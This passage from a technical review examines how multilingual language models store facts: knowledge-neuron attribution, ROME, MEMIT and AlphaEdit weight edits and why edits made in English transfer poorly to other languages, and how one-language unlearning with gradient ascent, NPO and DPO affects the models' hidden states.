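and the first condition must also hold for $b$. $P$ is the probability of the right answer with the given neurons active, and the two thresholds define a small and a large drop. A full search would test every possible group. For ten neurons there are 1,023 groups but only 45 pairs, so the team tested only pairs. If a fact had three interchangeable neurons, switching off any two would leave the third, and this search would miss the group.

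Pairs of neurons that make up for each other's loss also appeared in BERT and GPT-2, which are not multilingual. Removing a fact from an English model can therefore fail even though the model has no Chinese copy of it. These pairs can also make integrated gradients misleading. If only one neuron varies at a time, both members of a pair score close to zero, because each compensates for the other. Varying the whole layer together divides the credit between them.

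The problem gets worse with several languages. Suppose that English prompts can use neuron $a$ or $b$, and Chinese prompts can use $b$ or $c$. The intersection contains only $b$. Switching off $b$ leaves $a$ for English and $c$ for Chinese, so the model can still recall the fact in both languages even though the researchers correctly identified the shared neuron. To remove the fact completely, they would have to switch off all three neurons. That would do more damage elsewhere, since each neuron may also help to express other facts.

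The neurons seem to contain information about whether a statement is true. Chen and colleagues used the neurons' average activation to separate true facts from false ones in mBERT. This gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.54 in English, compared with 0.36 for asking the model directly. However, the model's direct answers labelled nearly every statement as true, so this baseline was easy to beat.

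### Why the shared neurons cluster in the last layers

AMIG found shared fact neurons mainly in the last one or two layers of mBERT and mGPT. MATRICE also found a high proportion in the last few layers, although in the left-to-right models some were in the early and middle layers. This is puzzling because hidden states in different languages are most alike in the middle layers, and the last layers convert the answer into a particular language. Chen and colleagues suggest that language-independent facts are high-level features that a model can encode only in its last layers. That does not fit the patching results of Dumas and Fierro, in which the concept or the subject was available in a shared form well before the last layers.

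The choice of score offers a simpler explanation. Integrated gradients measure the effect on the probability of the output word, and a neuron in the last layer can affect that probability directly without being specific to the fact. A neuron that makes city names more likely, or common words less likely, would raise both "Paris" and "巴黎" and would count as shared. It would also matter for many other facts, which is consistent with the experiments by von Rad and colleagues, where switching off other facts' neurons did large damage.

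Dividing each score by the total for its layer adds to the effect. If a middle layer spreads its contribution evenly over 1,000 neurons, each gets a score of about 0.001. If five neurons produce most of the last layer's contribution, each gets nearly 0.2. A threshold based on the highest score in the whole network will select the five late neurons and none of the 1,000, even if the middle layer contributes more in total. Geva and colleagues found that feed-forward layers usually produce their output by summing over many neurons, so such a threshold could easily miss a shared store.

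Causal tracing gives a different location. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) found that restoring states at the last token of the subject had a strong effect in the early layers in all six languages tested. Tracing finds states that are enough to restore the answer, while gradient scores find neurons that the answer's probability is sensitive to. Both methods could be right, since a model could recall Paris at "France" in an early layer and adjust the probability of "Paris" in the last one.

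*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examined such late neurons in one small English model, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, by applying the method of Dai and colleagues to its last layer with 20 prompts. Eight neurons were each among the highest-scoring for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the prompts covered subjects as different as Paris, Jupiter and gold. Neurons that stored facts should differ between such prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that adjusts predictions in general, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance.

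Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, although removing a neuron with a high positive score should lower it. The neurons may interact, or the ranking may have included neurons with strong negative effects. Balogh argues that these neurons control how strongly the model expresses an answer that attention has already supplied. In a separate test on 160 prompts, ranking possible answers using only the contributions of the layer's other neurons put the right answer in the top ten just 11% of the time, and "Paris" came 6,092nd for the capital of France.

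If the shared neurons in mGPT or Llama work like this, switching them off would suppress facts in many languages without removing them from the model. But the result comes from one layer of a small English model, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT, the model in which Dai's team found knowledge neurons.

### Contribution, storage and where to edit

Niu and colleagues object that such neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge. When they switched off BERT's neuron for "these" and "those", the model also became less likely to predict "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but occurs more often with plurals. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to appear together, not the grammatical rule.

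Von Rad and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. Switching off neurons found with Arabic prompts damaged the same fact in English more than switching off another fact's neurons did, even though the answers are written in different scripts. Patterns of words within one language would not easily explain this. However, the effect was small with the least suitable tokenizer, and it does not show that the neurons contain the fact.

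Niu and colleagues found that editing two to five neurons overturned at most 5.2% of a model's grammatical choices. For facts, they cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9% from an evaluation by Yao and colleagues. Cao's team edited many more neurons and removed more facts, but also changed most unrelated answers. The two studies suggest a trade-off, because a model often keeps giving the answer when few neurons are edited but loses much else when many are.

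Edits to weights have a related weakness, because they can change a model's answer to one kind of prompt while leaving the original fact available through another. Niu and colleagues used ROME, an editing method developed by Meng and colleagues, to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when a prompt began with "Ottawa", it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

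Hase and colleagues give reasons to doubt that better localization would solve these problems. Their finding that causal tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed came first from edits that replace facts. In GPT-J, these edits succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict.

They therefore repeated the analysis with other kinds of edit, including erasure, which they defined as making the true answer as unlikely as possible. Across all the kinds of edit and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. Knowing where tracing located the fact added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses, a case of little practical interest.

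Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Cao and colleagues treat the success of their edits as proof that they found the right shared fact neurons, but the findings of Hase and colleagues mean that a successful edit alone cannot confirm the scores for single neurons. The findings do not refute those scores, because Hase and colleagues tested whole layers in English models.

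Hase and colleagues conclude that understanding how a model works may not always help to change it. Niu and colleagues accept the tracing result but reject that conclusion. They blame methods that look only at feed-forward layers, and expect an account that includes attention to give better control. Until such an account exists, a developer has to find a suitable layer by trying edits and measuring the results. A developer who tests only in English will find a layer where an edit changes English answers, but the same edit may have no effect on a Chinese prompt that produces a different key at that layer.

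## Why a weight edit made in one language misses others

In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether weight edits made in one language carry over to another in models that generate text. They translated a set of English questions into Chinese, edited several 7-billion-parameter models in one language, and asked reworded questions in both. After ROME edits in English, a Chinese-adapted version of Llama gave exactly the new answer to 87.9% of the English questions and 6.8% of the Chinese ones. After edits in Chinese, it did so for 39.9% of the Chinese questions and 8.9% of the English ones.

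The main measure gives partial credit for overlapping words, which makes the transfer look better than it was. On that measure, ROME's English edits scored 94.6 in English and 26.7 in Chinese. Plain fine-tuning scored 22.1 in Chinese even though it produced the exact new answer to fewer than 1% of the English questions, so most of ROME's 26.7 is probably overlap that any plausible answer would get.

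One of the seven methods did not change the weights and instead put the new fact into the prompt, along with worked examples. When the prompt stated the fact in English, the model answered 69.7% of the Chinese questions exactly right. The model could therefore carry a fact from English into Chinese when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure to transfer came from the weight edit.

Edits also generalize poorly within one language. ROME's English edits produced no exact answers, even in English, when a question required a further step of reasoning from the new fact. *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies below 5% for weight edits on such questions, averaged over eight languages. Much of that failure would presumably remain if the edits and questions were all in English.

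*Editing Across Languages*, a survey by Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), lists limited transfer as a general weakness of weight editing. It adds that the results are sensitive to tokenization and to how well neurons align between languages. ROME can illustrate what this alignment means because its edit has an exact formula.

### What ROME writes into the weights

ROME changes only the second matrix, $W$, of one feed-forward layer. Suppose that a developer wants the model to name Rome as the capital of France. The method first computes the key $k_1$ for "France" in that layer, averaged over several random openings to the text. It then searches for a value $v_1$, an output that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer returned it at "France". The layer currently returns $Wk_1$, so the edit has to add the difference, which is the edit residual:

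$$r_1 = v_1 - Wk_1$$

Many changes to the matrix would add $r_1$ at this key. ROME picks the one that disturbs the layer's output least on ordinary text. If $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the keys in such text, the solution is

$$\Delta W = r_1\,\frac{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_1}$$

This is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is why the method's full name is Rank-One Model Editing. Now let $k_2$ be the key that "法国" produces in the same layer. The edit adds

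$$\Delta W k_2 = \alpha\, r_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_1}$$

to the layer's output. Every prompt in every language therefore receives the same vector $r_1$, and only the amount differs. For the English key, $\alpha$ is 1 by construction. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 for the Chinese key, the Chinese prompt receives a tenth of a vector that ROME designed to produce an English word.

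Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured $\alpha$ for edits in English. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, $\alpha$ reached about 0.4 for German near layer 12 but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. At layer 20, where they made their ROME edits, $\alpha$ averaged 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu.

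This order would be surprising if language family determined it, because Hindi and Urdu are distantly related to English and Chinese is unrelated. *MLaKE* (2025), a multilingual test set for editing, found better transfer within language families than between them. Verma's team points instead to word order, because Chinese and English both normally put the verb before the object. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from four target languages, since German is both the closest relative of English and the only one that uses the Latin alphabet, and the amount of training text may also matter.

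### Interchangeable subjects with different keys

These small values of $\alpha$ seem inconsistent with the patching experiments, in which an instruction built from an English prompt often worked on a subject in another language. If the model can use "Alemania" much as it uses "Germany", we might expect the two words to produce similar keys.

One reason they need not is the factor $C^{-1}$, which discounts whatever many keys have in common. Imagine a layer with three neurons. The first is strongly active for nearly all text, the second responds to "France" and the third to "法国". The two keys might be

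$$k_{\text{en}} = (3, 1, 0), \qquad k_{\text{zh}} = (3, 0, 1)$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.9. Suppose that the squared activations average 9, 0.1 and 0.1 over ordinary text, and ignore correlations between the neurons. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{9/9}{9/9 + 1/0.1} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.09$$

The edit makes little use of the first neuron, because relying on it would change the answers to thousands of unrelated questions. It writes almost entirely through the neuron for "France", which is inactive when the prompt is in Chinese. An edit that protects other facts well therefore also depends on the details of the English key.

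Another reason is that a key belongs to one layer, while patching copies a whole hidden state. Different neurons can produce similar states, and later attention heads may use only a few directions of a state, which can match even when the rest differs. Verma and colleagues accept this and do not treat their results as evidence against shared representations.

### The direction of the edit

Suppose now that $\alpha$ were 1, and the Chinese prompt received all of $r_1$. The model would still have to write "罗马" and not "Rome", and that may take a different vector. To find out, Verma's team also ran ROME's search in each target language. This gives a second residual, $r_2$, which is what an edit made directly in that language would write. The shortfall of the English edit is then

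$$g = r_2 - \alpha r_1$$

Any vector can be split into a part along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it, so let $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^{\perp}$. The shortfall becomes $(\gamma-\alpha)r_1 + r_2^{\perp}$. Its two parts are perpendicular, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

A stronger or weaker edit could correct the first term, which is an error in size. The second term is an error in direction, so no multiple of $r_1$ can reduce it.

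The table applies the formula to the averages for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20. The formula holds for each fact separately, so averages can only illustrate it. All lengths are in units of the English residual, and the last column shows the gap for the unedited model ($\alpha = 0$).

| Tested in | α | γ | Orthogonal part | Gap | Gap without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
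| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The English edit covers about 8% of the distance to the change a German edit would have made, and less than 1% of the equivalent distance for Hindi and Urdu. The orthogonal part makes up over 90% of the squared gap in every language, so choosing a better edit strength would help little. For German, even the ideal strength, $\alpha = \gamma$, would only lower the gap from 0.95 to 0.91.

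The two residuals are still related, though. The German averages correspond to a cosine of about 0.46 between them, and the Hindi averages to about 0.25. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

To test whether a developer could learn the missing direction from the English residual, Verma and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor to guess $r_2$ from $r_1$. The best explained 3.6% of the variation between facts in German and 0.8% in Urdu. That is much less than a cosine of 0.46 would suggest, possibly because the overlap between the residuals is mostly the same for every fact. For example, an English and a German edit may share a general push away from the model's first answer, but little that is specific to Rome. The predictors may also have missed something because they worked on compressed versions of the vectors. A method that also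 used the prompt or the key could do better.

### Whether the gap explains the failures

The choice of layer does not explain the mismatch. As in the English models, the place where a method locates a fact need not be the best place to edit it, so the team picked the most favourable of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts. The orthogonal part fell by only 0.09 to 0.14, to between 0.77 and 0.80. The test was generous because picking the layer required the target-language residual, which is not available when editing in English alone.

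A comparison within English is stronger evidence against the idea that language causes the mismatch. For 21 facts, the team also computed residuals for an English paraphrase and for an English sentence with the subject and object swapped.

| Wording compared with the original English prompt | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.718 |
| English, subject and object swapped | 0.829 |
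| German | 0.826 |
| Urdu | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.941 |
| Chinese | 1.031 |

Most of the mismatch appeared even without a change of language. Translating the sentence into German added no more mismatch than reordering it in English. For the other three languages, the mismatch was clearly higher than for the English paraphrase, by 0.25 on average.

Yet edits often carry over to English paraphrases. ROME's English edits worked for 87.9% of the reworded questions in the test by Wang and colleagues, though that test used a different model. An edit can therefore probably succeed even with an orthogonal part of about 0.7. The likely reason is that $v_2$ isn't the only output that would make the model answer "罗马". ROME's search stops at one vector that works, and there may be many others some distance away. The gap measures only the distance to $v_2$, so an edit with a large gap could still produce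 the answer by reaching one of the others.

In the paper's mathematical analysis, the effect on the answer depends, to a first approximation, only on the part of the gap that lies along the direction the later layers use to score the right word. To this approximation, even a large gap does no harm if it is at right angles to that direction. The team derives an upper limit on the damage from a given gap but no lower one.

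They found that the gap correlated only weakly with a penalty, defined as how much more a native edit improved the probability of the new answer than an English edit did. Over layers 12 to 24, the rank correlation was 0.22 for German, 0.20 for Urdu, 0.12 for Hindi and 0.11 for Chinese. The ordinary correlations were lower still, so the gap accounts for about 1% to 3% of the variation in the penalty. Knowing a fact's gap would hardly help a developer predict whether an English edit will work in Chinese.

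Of the two quantities, $\alpha$ is the more likely explanation for failures in distant languages. If the edit shifts the layer's output for the Hindi prompt by only 2.5% as much as for the English prompt, the answer is unlikely to change much, whatever the direction of the shift.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, from largely the same group, edits many at once and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the facts and those of $R_1$ are their residuals, the change in each layer is

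$$\Delta W = R_1K_1^{\top}\big(C + K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

A batch edit has a separate $\alpha$ for each pair of an edited fact and a tested fact. A Hindi question about France may receive a little of the residual for France and a little of the residuals for Japan, Mozart and every other fact in the batch. For Hindi and Urdu questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the leakage from other facts was 8 to 20 times as large as the intended signal. For German, it was 4 to 5 times as large.

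AlphaEdit, a later method, protects other facts better by adding a filter that removes the directions ordinary keys use most from the update. But the filter acts on keys, so it cannot turn $r_1$ towards $r_2$, and there is no reason to expect it to raise $\alpha$ for a key from another language.

Verma and colleagues report these results for AlphaEdit in Llama-3.1-8B, using English edits from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing editing methods. The first column of figures is the share of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one after the edit. The second is the average change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and the third is that change expressed as a factor.

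| Tested in | Prefers new answer | Average log change | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 7.86 | 2,600 |
| German | 89.6% | 4.63 | 102 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 0.16 | 1.2 |

The factors show that the edits had little effect in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, although the percentages alone suggest that more than half of the edits reached those languages. In many cases the model must have already preferred the false answer, or nearly preferred it, before the edit, which is plausible for facts it knows poorly in Urdu.

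The German results don't fit the explanation based on direction. English edits shifted German answers by 4.63, while AlphaEdit's German edits shifted them by only 2.08. A German edit writes the German residual, so if distance from that residual decided the outcome, German edits should have shifted German answers more than English edits did.

The ROME results on the same data are weak evidence about transfer because the English edits often failed even in English. After an English edit, Llama preferred the new answer in only 50.8% of cases in English, compared with 72.6% in German, and the average log change in English was just 0.24. MEMIT did worse and moved the English answers in the wrong direction.

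ROME worked properly in the other model, Gemma-3-4B, and the pattern is clearer there. English edits produced a log change of 2.58 in English, 0.64 in German, 0.25 in Hindi, and less than 0.04 in Urdu and Chinese. German and Chinese edits affected English much more than English edits affected German and Chinese. German edits produced a change of 2.09 in English and 2.78 in German, and Chinese edits produced a change of 0.85 in English and 0.98 in Chinese. Ifergan's team found the same asymmetry between French and English in Mistral. A developer who edits only in English may therefore be using the source language whose edits transfer least.

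AlphaEdit in Gemma is an exception. Its English edits shifted every language by 6 to 14. But its Urdu edits shifted English by 12.8 and Urdu by only 1.9, so these shifts look more like a general disturbance of the model than like facts passing from one language to another.

### Editing both languages at once

Most tests of this kind use facts from English datasets, translated. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, went the other way and built 1,010 false facts in Chinese first, many of them about Chinese history and literature, before adding English versions. They then edited about 1,000 facts at a time with MEMIT and two other methods. For Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, the accuracy on the edited questions was:

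| Edited in | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

Edits made in English scored 44.4% when tested in Chinese, while edits made in Chinese scored 19.6% when tested in English. Both scores probably mean almost no transfer, so the gap is weak evidence that English edits transfer better. PMET, a variant of MEMIT that hardly worked in this model, scored about 42% to 43% in Chinese and 20% in English, whichever language the team edited. The score counts matching tokens, so the model probably gets about the same scores without any successful edit.

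The last row of the table shows that edits to the same fact in two languages hardly interfere with each other. Hu and colleagues could give the model one false answer in Chinese and a different one in English. They report that the two edits change the hidden states in nearly perpendicular directions, and that a joint edit produces almost exactly the sum of the two changes. They conclude from this that the model stores its knowledge of each language in a separate subspace.

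The formula for MEMIT gives a more modest explanation. If the Chinese and English keys are unrelated once $C^{-1}$ has discounted what they share, all the terms that mix the two languages drop out, and the joint update is the sum of the separate ones. Additivity is then only another sign that $\alpha$ is close to zero. It describes where the editor writes, but the original fact may have come from other layers or from weights that both languages use.

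### Aligning the languages before the edit

If the keys are the obstacle, a developer could try to make them more similar across languages before editing. Verma and colleagues trained the feed-forward weights in layers 16 to 25 on pairs of translated facts. The training rewarded the model for producing similar activations at the subject in both languages, and different activations for different facts. A second objective, predicting Wikipedia text, was meant to preserve the model's general ability.

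This raised $\alpha$ a great deal. The table again shows averages for ROME at layer 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, with the gap calculated from them.

| Tested in | α before | α after | Gap before | Gap after | Prefers new answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
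| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

The gap hardly closed, because the training aligned the keys but left the residuals as different as before. In Hindi and Urdu, the gap widened. An English edit brings the output closer to what a native edit would produce only when $\alpha$ is less than twice $\gamma$. For Hindi after the training, $\gamma$ was 0.261 and $\alpha$ was 0.618, so the English edit overshoots and does worse on this measure than no edit.

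Changes in the answers did not match changes in the gap. Urdu answers improved although the Urdu gap grew, and German answers got worse although the German gap shrank slightly. Some of this may have nothing to do with languages. ROME's success in English itself rose from 50.8% to 63.6% in the aligned model, so the training may have made the layer easier to edit. Results were just as mixed with other methods and in Gemma.

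The alignment also lowered accuracy on a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, from 50% to 45% in English and from 45% to 37% in Urdu, where guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Longer training did far more damage. In Gemma, a measure of how badly the model predicts Urdu text rose from about 15 to nearly 300 by the fifth pass through the data.

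### Removing a fact instead of replacing it

All of these experiments insert a new answer. Removal requires less, because the model only has to stop producing "巴黎" (Paris) in Chinese, without learning to produce "罗马" (Rome) instead. The argument that follows is an inference from ROME's formula, and neither Verma's team nor Hu's team tested it.

Let $u$ be the direction in the layer's output that raises the score of "巴黎" in the later layers. To a first approximation, an English edit changes that score by

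$$\alpha\,(u\cdot r_1)$$

The orthogonal part of $r_2$ does not appear here. Any residual with a large enough negative component along $u$ is enough for removal, whatever its other components. Directional error, which accounts for most of the gap for insertion, could therefore matter much less for removal.

The factor $\alpha$ remains. Take the most favourable case, in which the layer returns the same vector $v$ for "France" and for its name in the other language. The developer deletes that vector through the English key by setting $r_1 = -v$. In the other language the layer then returns

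$$v - \alpha v = (1-\alpha)\,v$$

With the averages from Llama-3.1-8B, 79% of the vector would survive in German, 91% in Chinese, 97.5% in Hindi and 98.5% in Urdu. The English edit would leave most of the fact in place in each of these languages, even though the same matrix holds identical content for English and the other language. To remove all of it in Hindi, the developer would have to make the English edit 40 times as strong, which would also multiply its side effects on every other key by 40.

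By this reasoning, alignment might help removal more than it helped insertion. After the training, the same calculation leaves 14% of the vector in German, 38% in Hindi, 42% in Chinese and 48% in Urdu. Whether the answer would disappear depends on how much of the vector the later layers need and on what other layers supply.

Edits that went wrong suggest that damage, too, can stay mostly within the language of the edit. When Hu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 1,000 Chinese edits in Mistral-7B, the model kept only 12% of its answers to unrelated Chinese questions but 86% of its answers to unrelated English ones. A Chinese-adapted Llama 2 showed almost the same split. In other cases the damage spread. English edits in Mistral changed more of the unrelated answers in Chinese (45%) than in English (26%), and AlphaEdit's Chinese edits in Llama-3 ruined the model's performance in both languages.

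The statistics that an editor uses to protect other facts may explain part of this. Verma and colleagues estimated these statistics, $C$, from English Wikipedia. If Hu's team did something similar, their method would have protected the keys that are common in English text but not the Chinese ones. The edit would then damage other facts in Chinese without removing the intended fact there.

A direct test of removal would measure the probability of the old answer by itself. The two measures in the AlphaEdit table compare the new answer with the old, so they cannot distinguish a drop in the probability of Paris from a rise in the probability of Rome. The test would delete the fact through its English key, without inserting a replacement, and measure how far the probability of "巴黎" (Paris) falls compared with the answers to unrelated Chinese facts. If $\alpha$ is the main obstacle, the size of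 the fall should track $\alpha$ across languages, and adding the Chinese key to the edit should close most of the gap between Chinese and English.

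## What unlearning in one language changes inside the model

Unlearning is less targeted than a weight edit, which calculates a change to one matrix. In unlearning, the developer trains the whole model a little longer on examples that push it away from the unwanted answers. The examples are usually in one language, but the training can change any weight, so researchers have to compare the model before and after to find out what changed and which languages it affected.

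### How unlearning objectives work

Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the opposite. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, it minimises

$$J_{\text{GA}} = \sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

which lowers the probability of each token $y_t$ given the question and the preceding tokens. A logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing after the model has stopped giving the answer. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report that gradient ascent reduced a score for general ability to zero in all three models they tested in English.

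Developers therefore usually add a retain set of questions that the model should still answer. Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the unwanted answers with ordinary training on the retain set. A variant, GradDiff-KL, also penalises changes in the model's predictions.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the answer fades. If $r$ is the answer's probability divided by its probability in a frozen reference model, NPO minimises

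$$J_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)$$

The derivative, $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, gives the strength of the push on the log-probability. With $\beta = 1$, it falls from 1 at $r = 1$ to 0.18 at $r = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $r = 0.01$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the model something to say instead. Each question comes with a preferred reply $y^+$, such as "I'm not sure", and a dispreferred one, $y^-$, which is the true answer. The model minimises

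$$J_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two terms matters, so the model can do well by making refusals more likely while it represents the true answer as clearly as before. DPO rewards suppression at least as much as erasure.

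### Invented authors in five languages

Xiang and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, to control which facts a model learned and in which language. One such author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, supposedly born in Kuwait City in 1956. The team translated the questions from English into German, Turkish, Russian and Chinese. German is related to English and uses the same script, Turkish is unrelated but uses the same script, Russian is related but uses a different script, and Chinese is unrelated and uses a different script.

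The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B about all the authors in one language, then used DPO in one language to make the models forget two of them. They then asked the models about those two authors in all five languages. A separate language model scored each reply by whether it and the true answer implied each other. Human evaluators agreed with its judgements 89% of the time.

In the table, each column is for models taught and tested in the language at the top. The first row gives their score out of 100 before unlearning, and the other rows show the change in that score after unlearning in the language on the left. Qwen's figure comes first, then Gemma's.

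| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 93 / 97 | 82 / 91 | 90 / 95 | 95 / 90 | 99 / 91 |
| English | −90 / −94 | 0 / −42 | −41 / −79 | −10 / −60 | −55 / −83 |
| Chinese | −7 / −11 | −77 / −83 | −3 / −20 | −6 / −10 | −17 / −15 |
| German | −17 / −54 | +2 / −3 | −86 / −95 | −11 / −2 | −29 / −68 |
| Russian | −13 / −26 | +2 / 0 | −10 / −16 | −90 / −90 | −16 / −4 |
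| Turkish | −16 / −41 | +6 / −4 | −8 / −41 | −3 / −7 | −95 / −84 |

Unlearning worked well when it was done in the language in which the model had learned the facts. When Qwen learned and unlearned them in English, its English score fell by 90 points, from 93. Unlearning in a different language had widely varying effects. Unlearning in English lowered Qwen's Turkish score by 55 points, from 99, when it had learned the facts in Turkish, but unlearning in Chinese lowered its English score by only 7 points when it had learned them in English.

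General damage doesn't explain the fall in Turkish, because the same model's Turkish score for the authors it was supposed to remember fell by only 2 points. The unlearning was much more selective than the neuron erasure by Cao and colleagues, which changed most unrelated answers.

Script seems to matter more than language family. In Qwen, unlearning in English reduced the German and Turkish scores far more than the Russian and Chinese ones, even though Russian is related to English and Turkish is not. One possible reason is that the authors' names are probably spelled much the same in German and Turkish as in English. A model that has learned to refuse questions containing "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" would recognise the name more easily in a Turkish question than in a Chinese one. The evidence that family matters is weaker. The Russian-taught Qwen lost 10 points (±3) and the Chinese-taught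 one lost none (±7).

Qwen scored only 4 to 16 in untaught languages before unlearning, so we can learn little about it from drops in those languages. A fall from 11 to 4 could easily come from fewer lucky guesses. Gemma's results are more informative because the English-taught version scored 86 in German without any German lessons about the authors. Unlearning in English then lowered its German score by 73 points, compared with only 49 for unlearning in German. The developer would have done better to unlearn in English, the language of the lessons, even if the goal was to stop German answers.

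The Gemma figures come from a single run with two forgotten authors (40 questions), so individual cells are unreliable. In one case, unlearning in Russian raised a Turkish-taught model's German score from 18 to 48. The Qwen figures are averages over five choices of authors.

### How an English question can remove a Turkish answer

The Qwen model taught in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, so it seems odd that training it to refuse the English questions would remove so many of its Turkish answers.

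Xiang's team tested whether the model was failing to retrieve the information or failing to express it. When they asked questions in English but told the model to answer in Turkish, the score rose by 33 points. The English-taught model scored 61 points higher on German questions when it answered in English rather than German. In many cases the model had retrieved the fact but could not state it in the language of the question. Wang's and Lu's teams found similar failures with real facts.

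An English question can therefore lead the model to information it learned in Turkish, and training it to refuse the English question can affect its answers in Turkish too. Language pairs that gained more from this kind of prompting also tended to show more transfer of unlearning, but the correlation was 0.50, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The model could readily use facts taught in English to answer German questions, yet unlearning in German lowered Qwen's English score by only 17 points.

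### Where the hidden states change

To find out where unlearning acts, the team compared hidden states at the last token of each question. They gave the model an English question and its translation and measured the cosine similarity of the two states after every layer, both before and after unlearning. They also compared the states for the same question before and after unlearning.

Unlearning hardly changed the similarity between languages until the later layers. States for the same question also stayed very similar for roughly the first two-thirds of the network and then diverged, although Chinese changed somewhat earlier. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves most of the shared middle layers intact and acts mainly where the model prepares its output, which would mean that it suppresses the facts rather than removing them.

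The Turkish result shows that at least part of the change affects something that English and Turkish share. We might have expected changes in late layers to stay within one language, because those layers are also where models put an answer into a particular language. A general tendency to refuse questions about certain authors would fit the result, because it could apply in any language.

However, similarity is weak evidence about recall. Two states can point in nearly the same direction but differ in the small part that contains a birthplace. In these models, even unrelated questions had highly similar states. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves do not show whether the model retrieves a fact.

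Measuring at the last token creates a further problem, because a late change there could reflect either suppression or early erasure. In the left-to-right models that Geva's and Fierro's teams studied, information about a subject builds up at the subject's own position, and the answer reaches the last token only in later layers. If unlearning had erased Kuwait City from what the early layers add at the author's name, the last token's state would still change mostly in the later layers, where the missing information would have arrived.

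Xiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence for suppression. At inference, without further training, they recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma, which would have been impossible if unlearning had erased everything behind the answers. These figures are upper estimates for someone with access to the model's internal states, which an ordinary user of a hosted model doesn't have. They also don't show what happened to the half that was not recovered in Qwen.

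### Earlier changes that the similarity curves miss

Another part of the analysis complicates the late-layer account. The team scaled the states to length one and used principal component analysis to plot them along the two directions in which they varied most. The states from before and after unlearning formed separate groups as early as layer 10 for Chinese questions, but mostly stayed in one broad group for English questions.

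This doesn't contradict the similarity curves. For two vectors of length one with a cosine of $c$, the squared distance between them is

$$d^2 = 2(1-c)$$

A cosine of 0.99 still leaves a distance of 0.14. If unlearning moves every question's state by that much in the same direction, the cosine barely changes, but the plot may show two groups.

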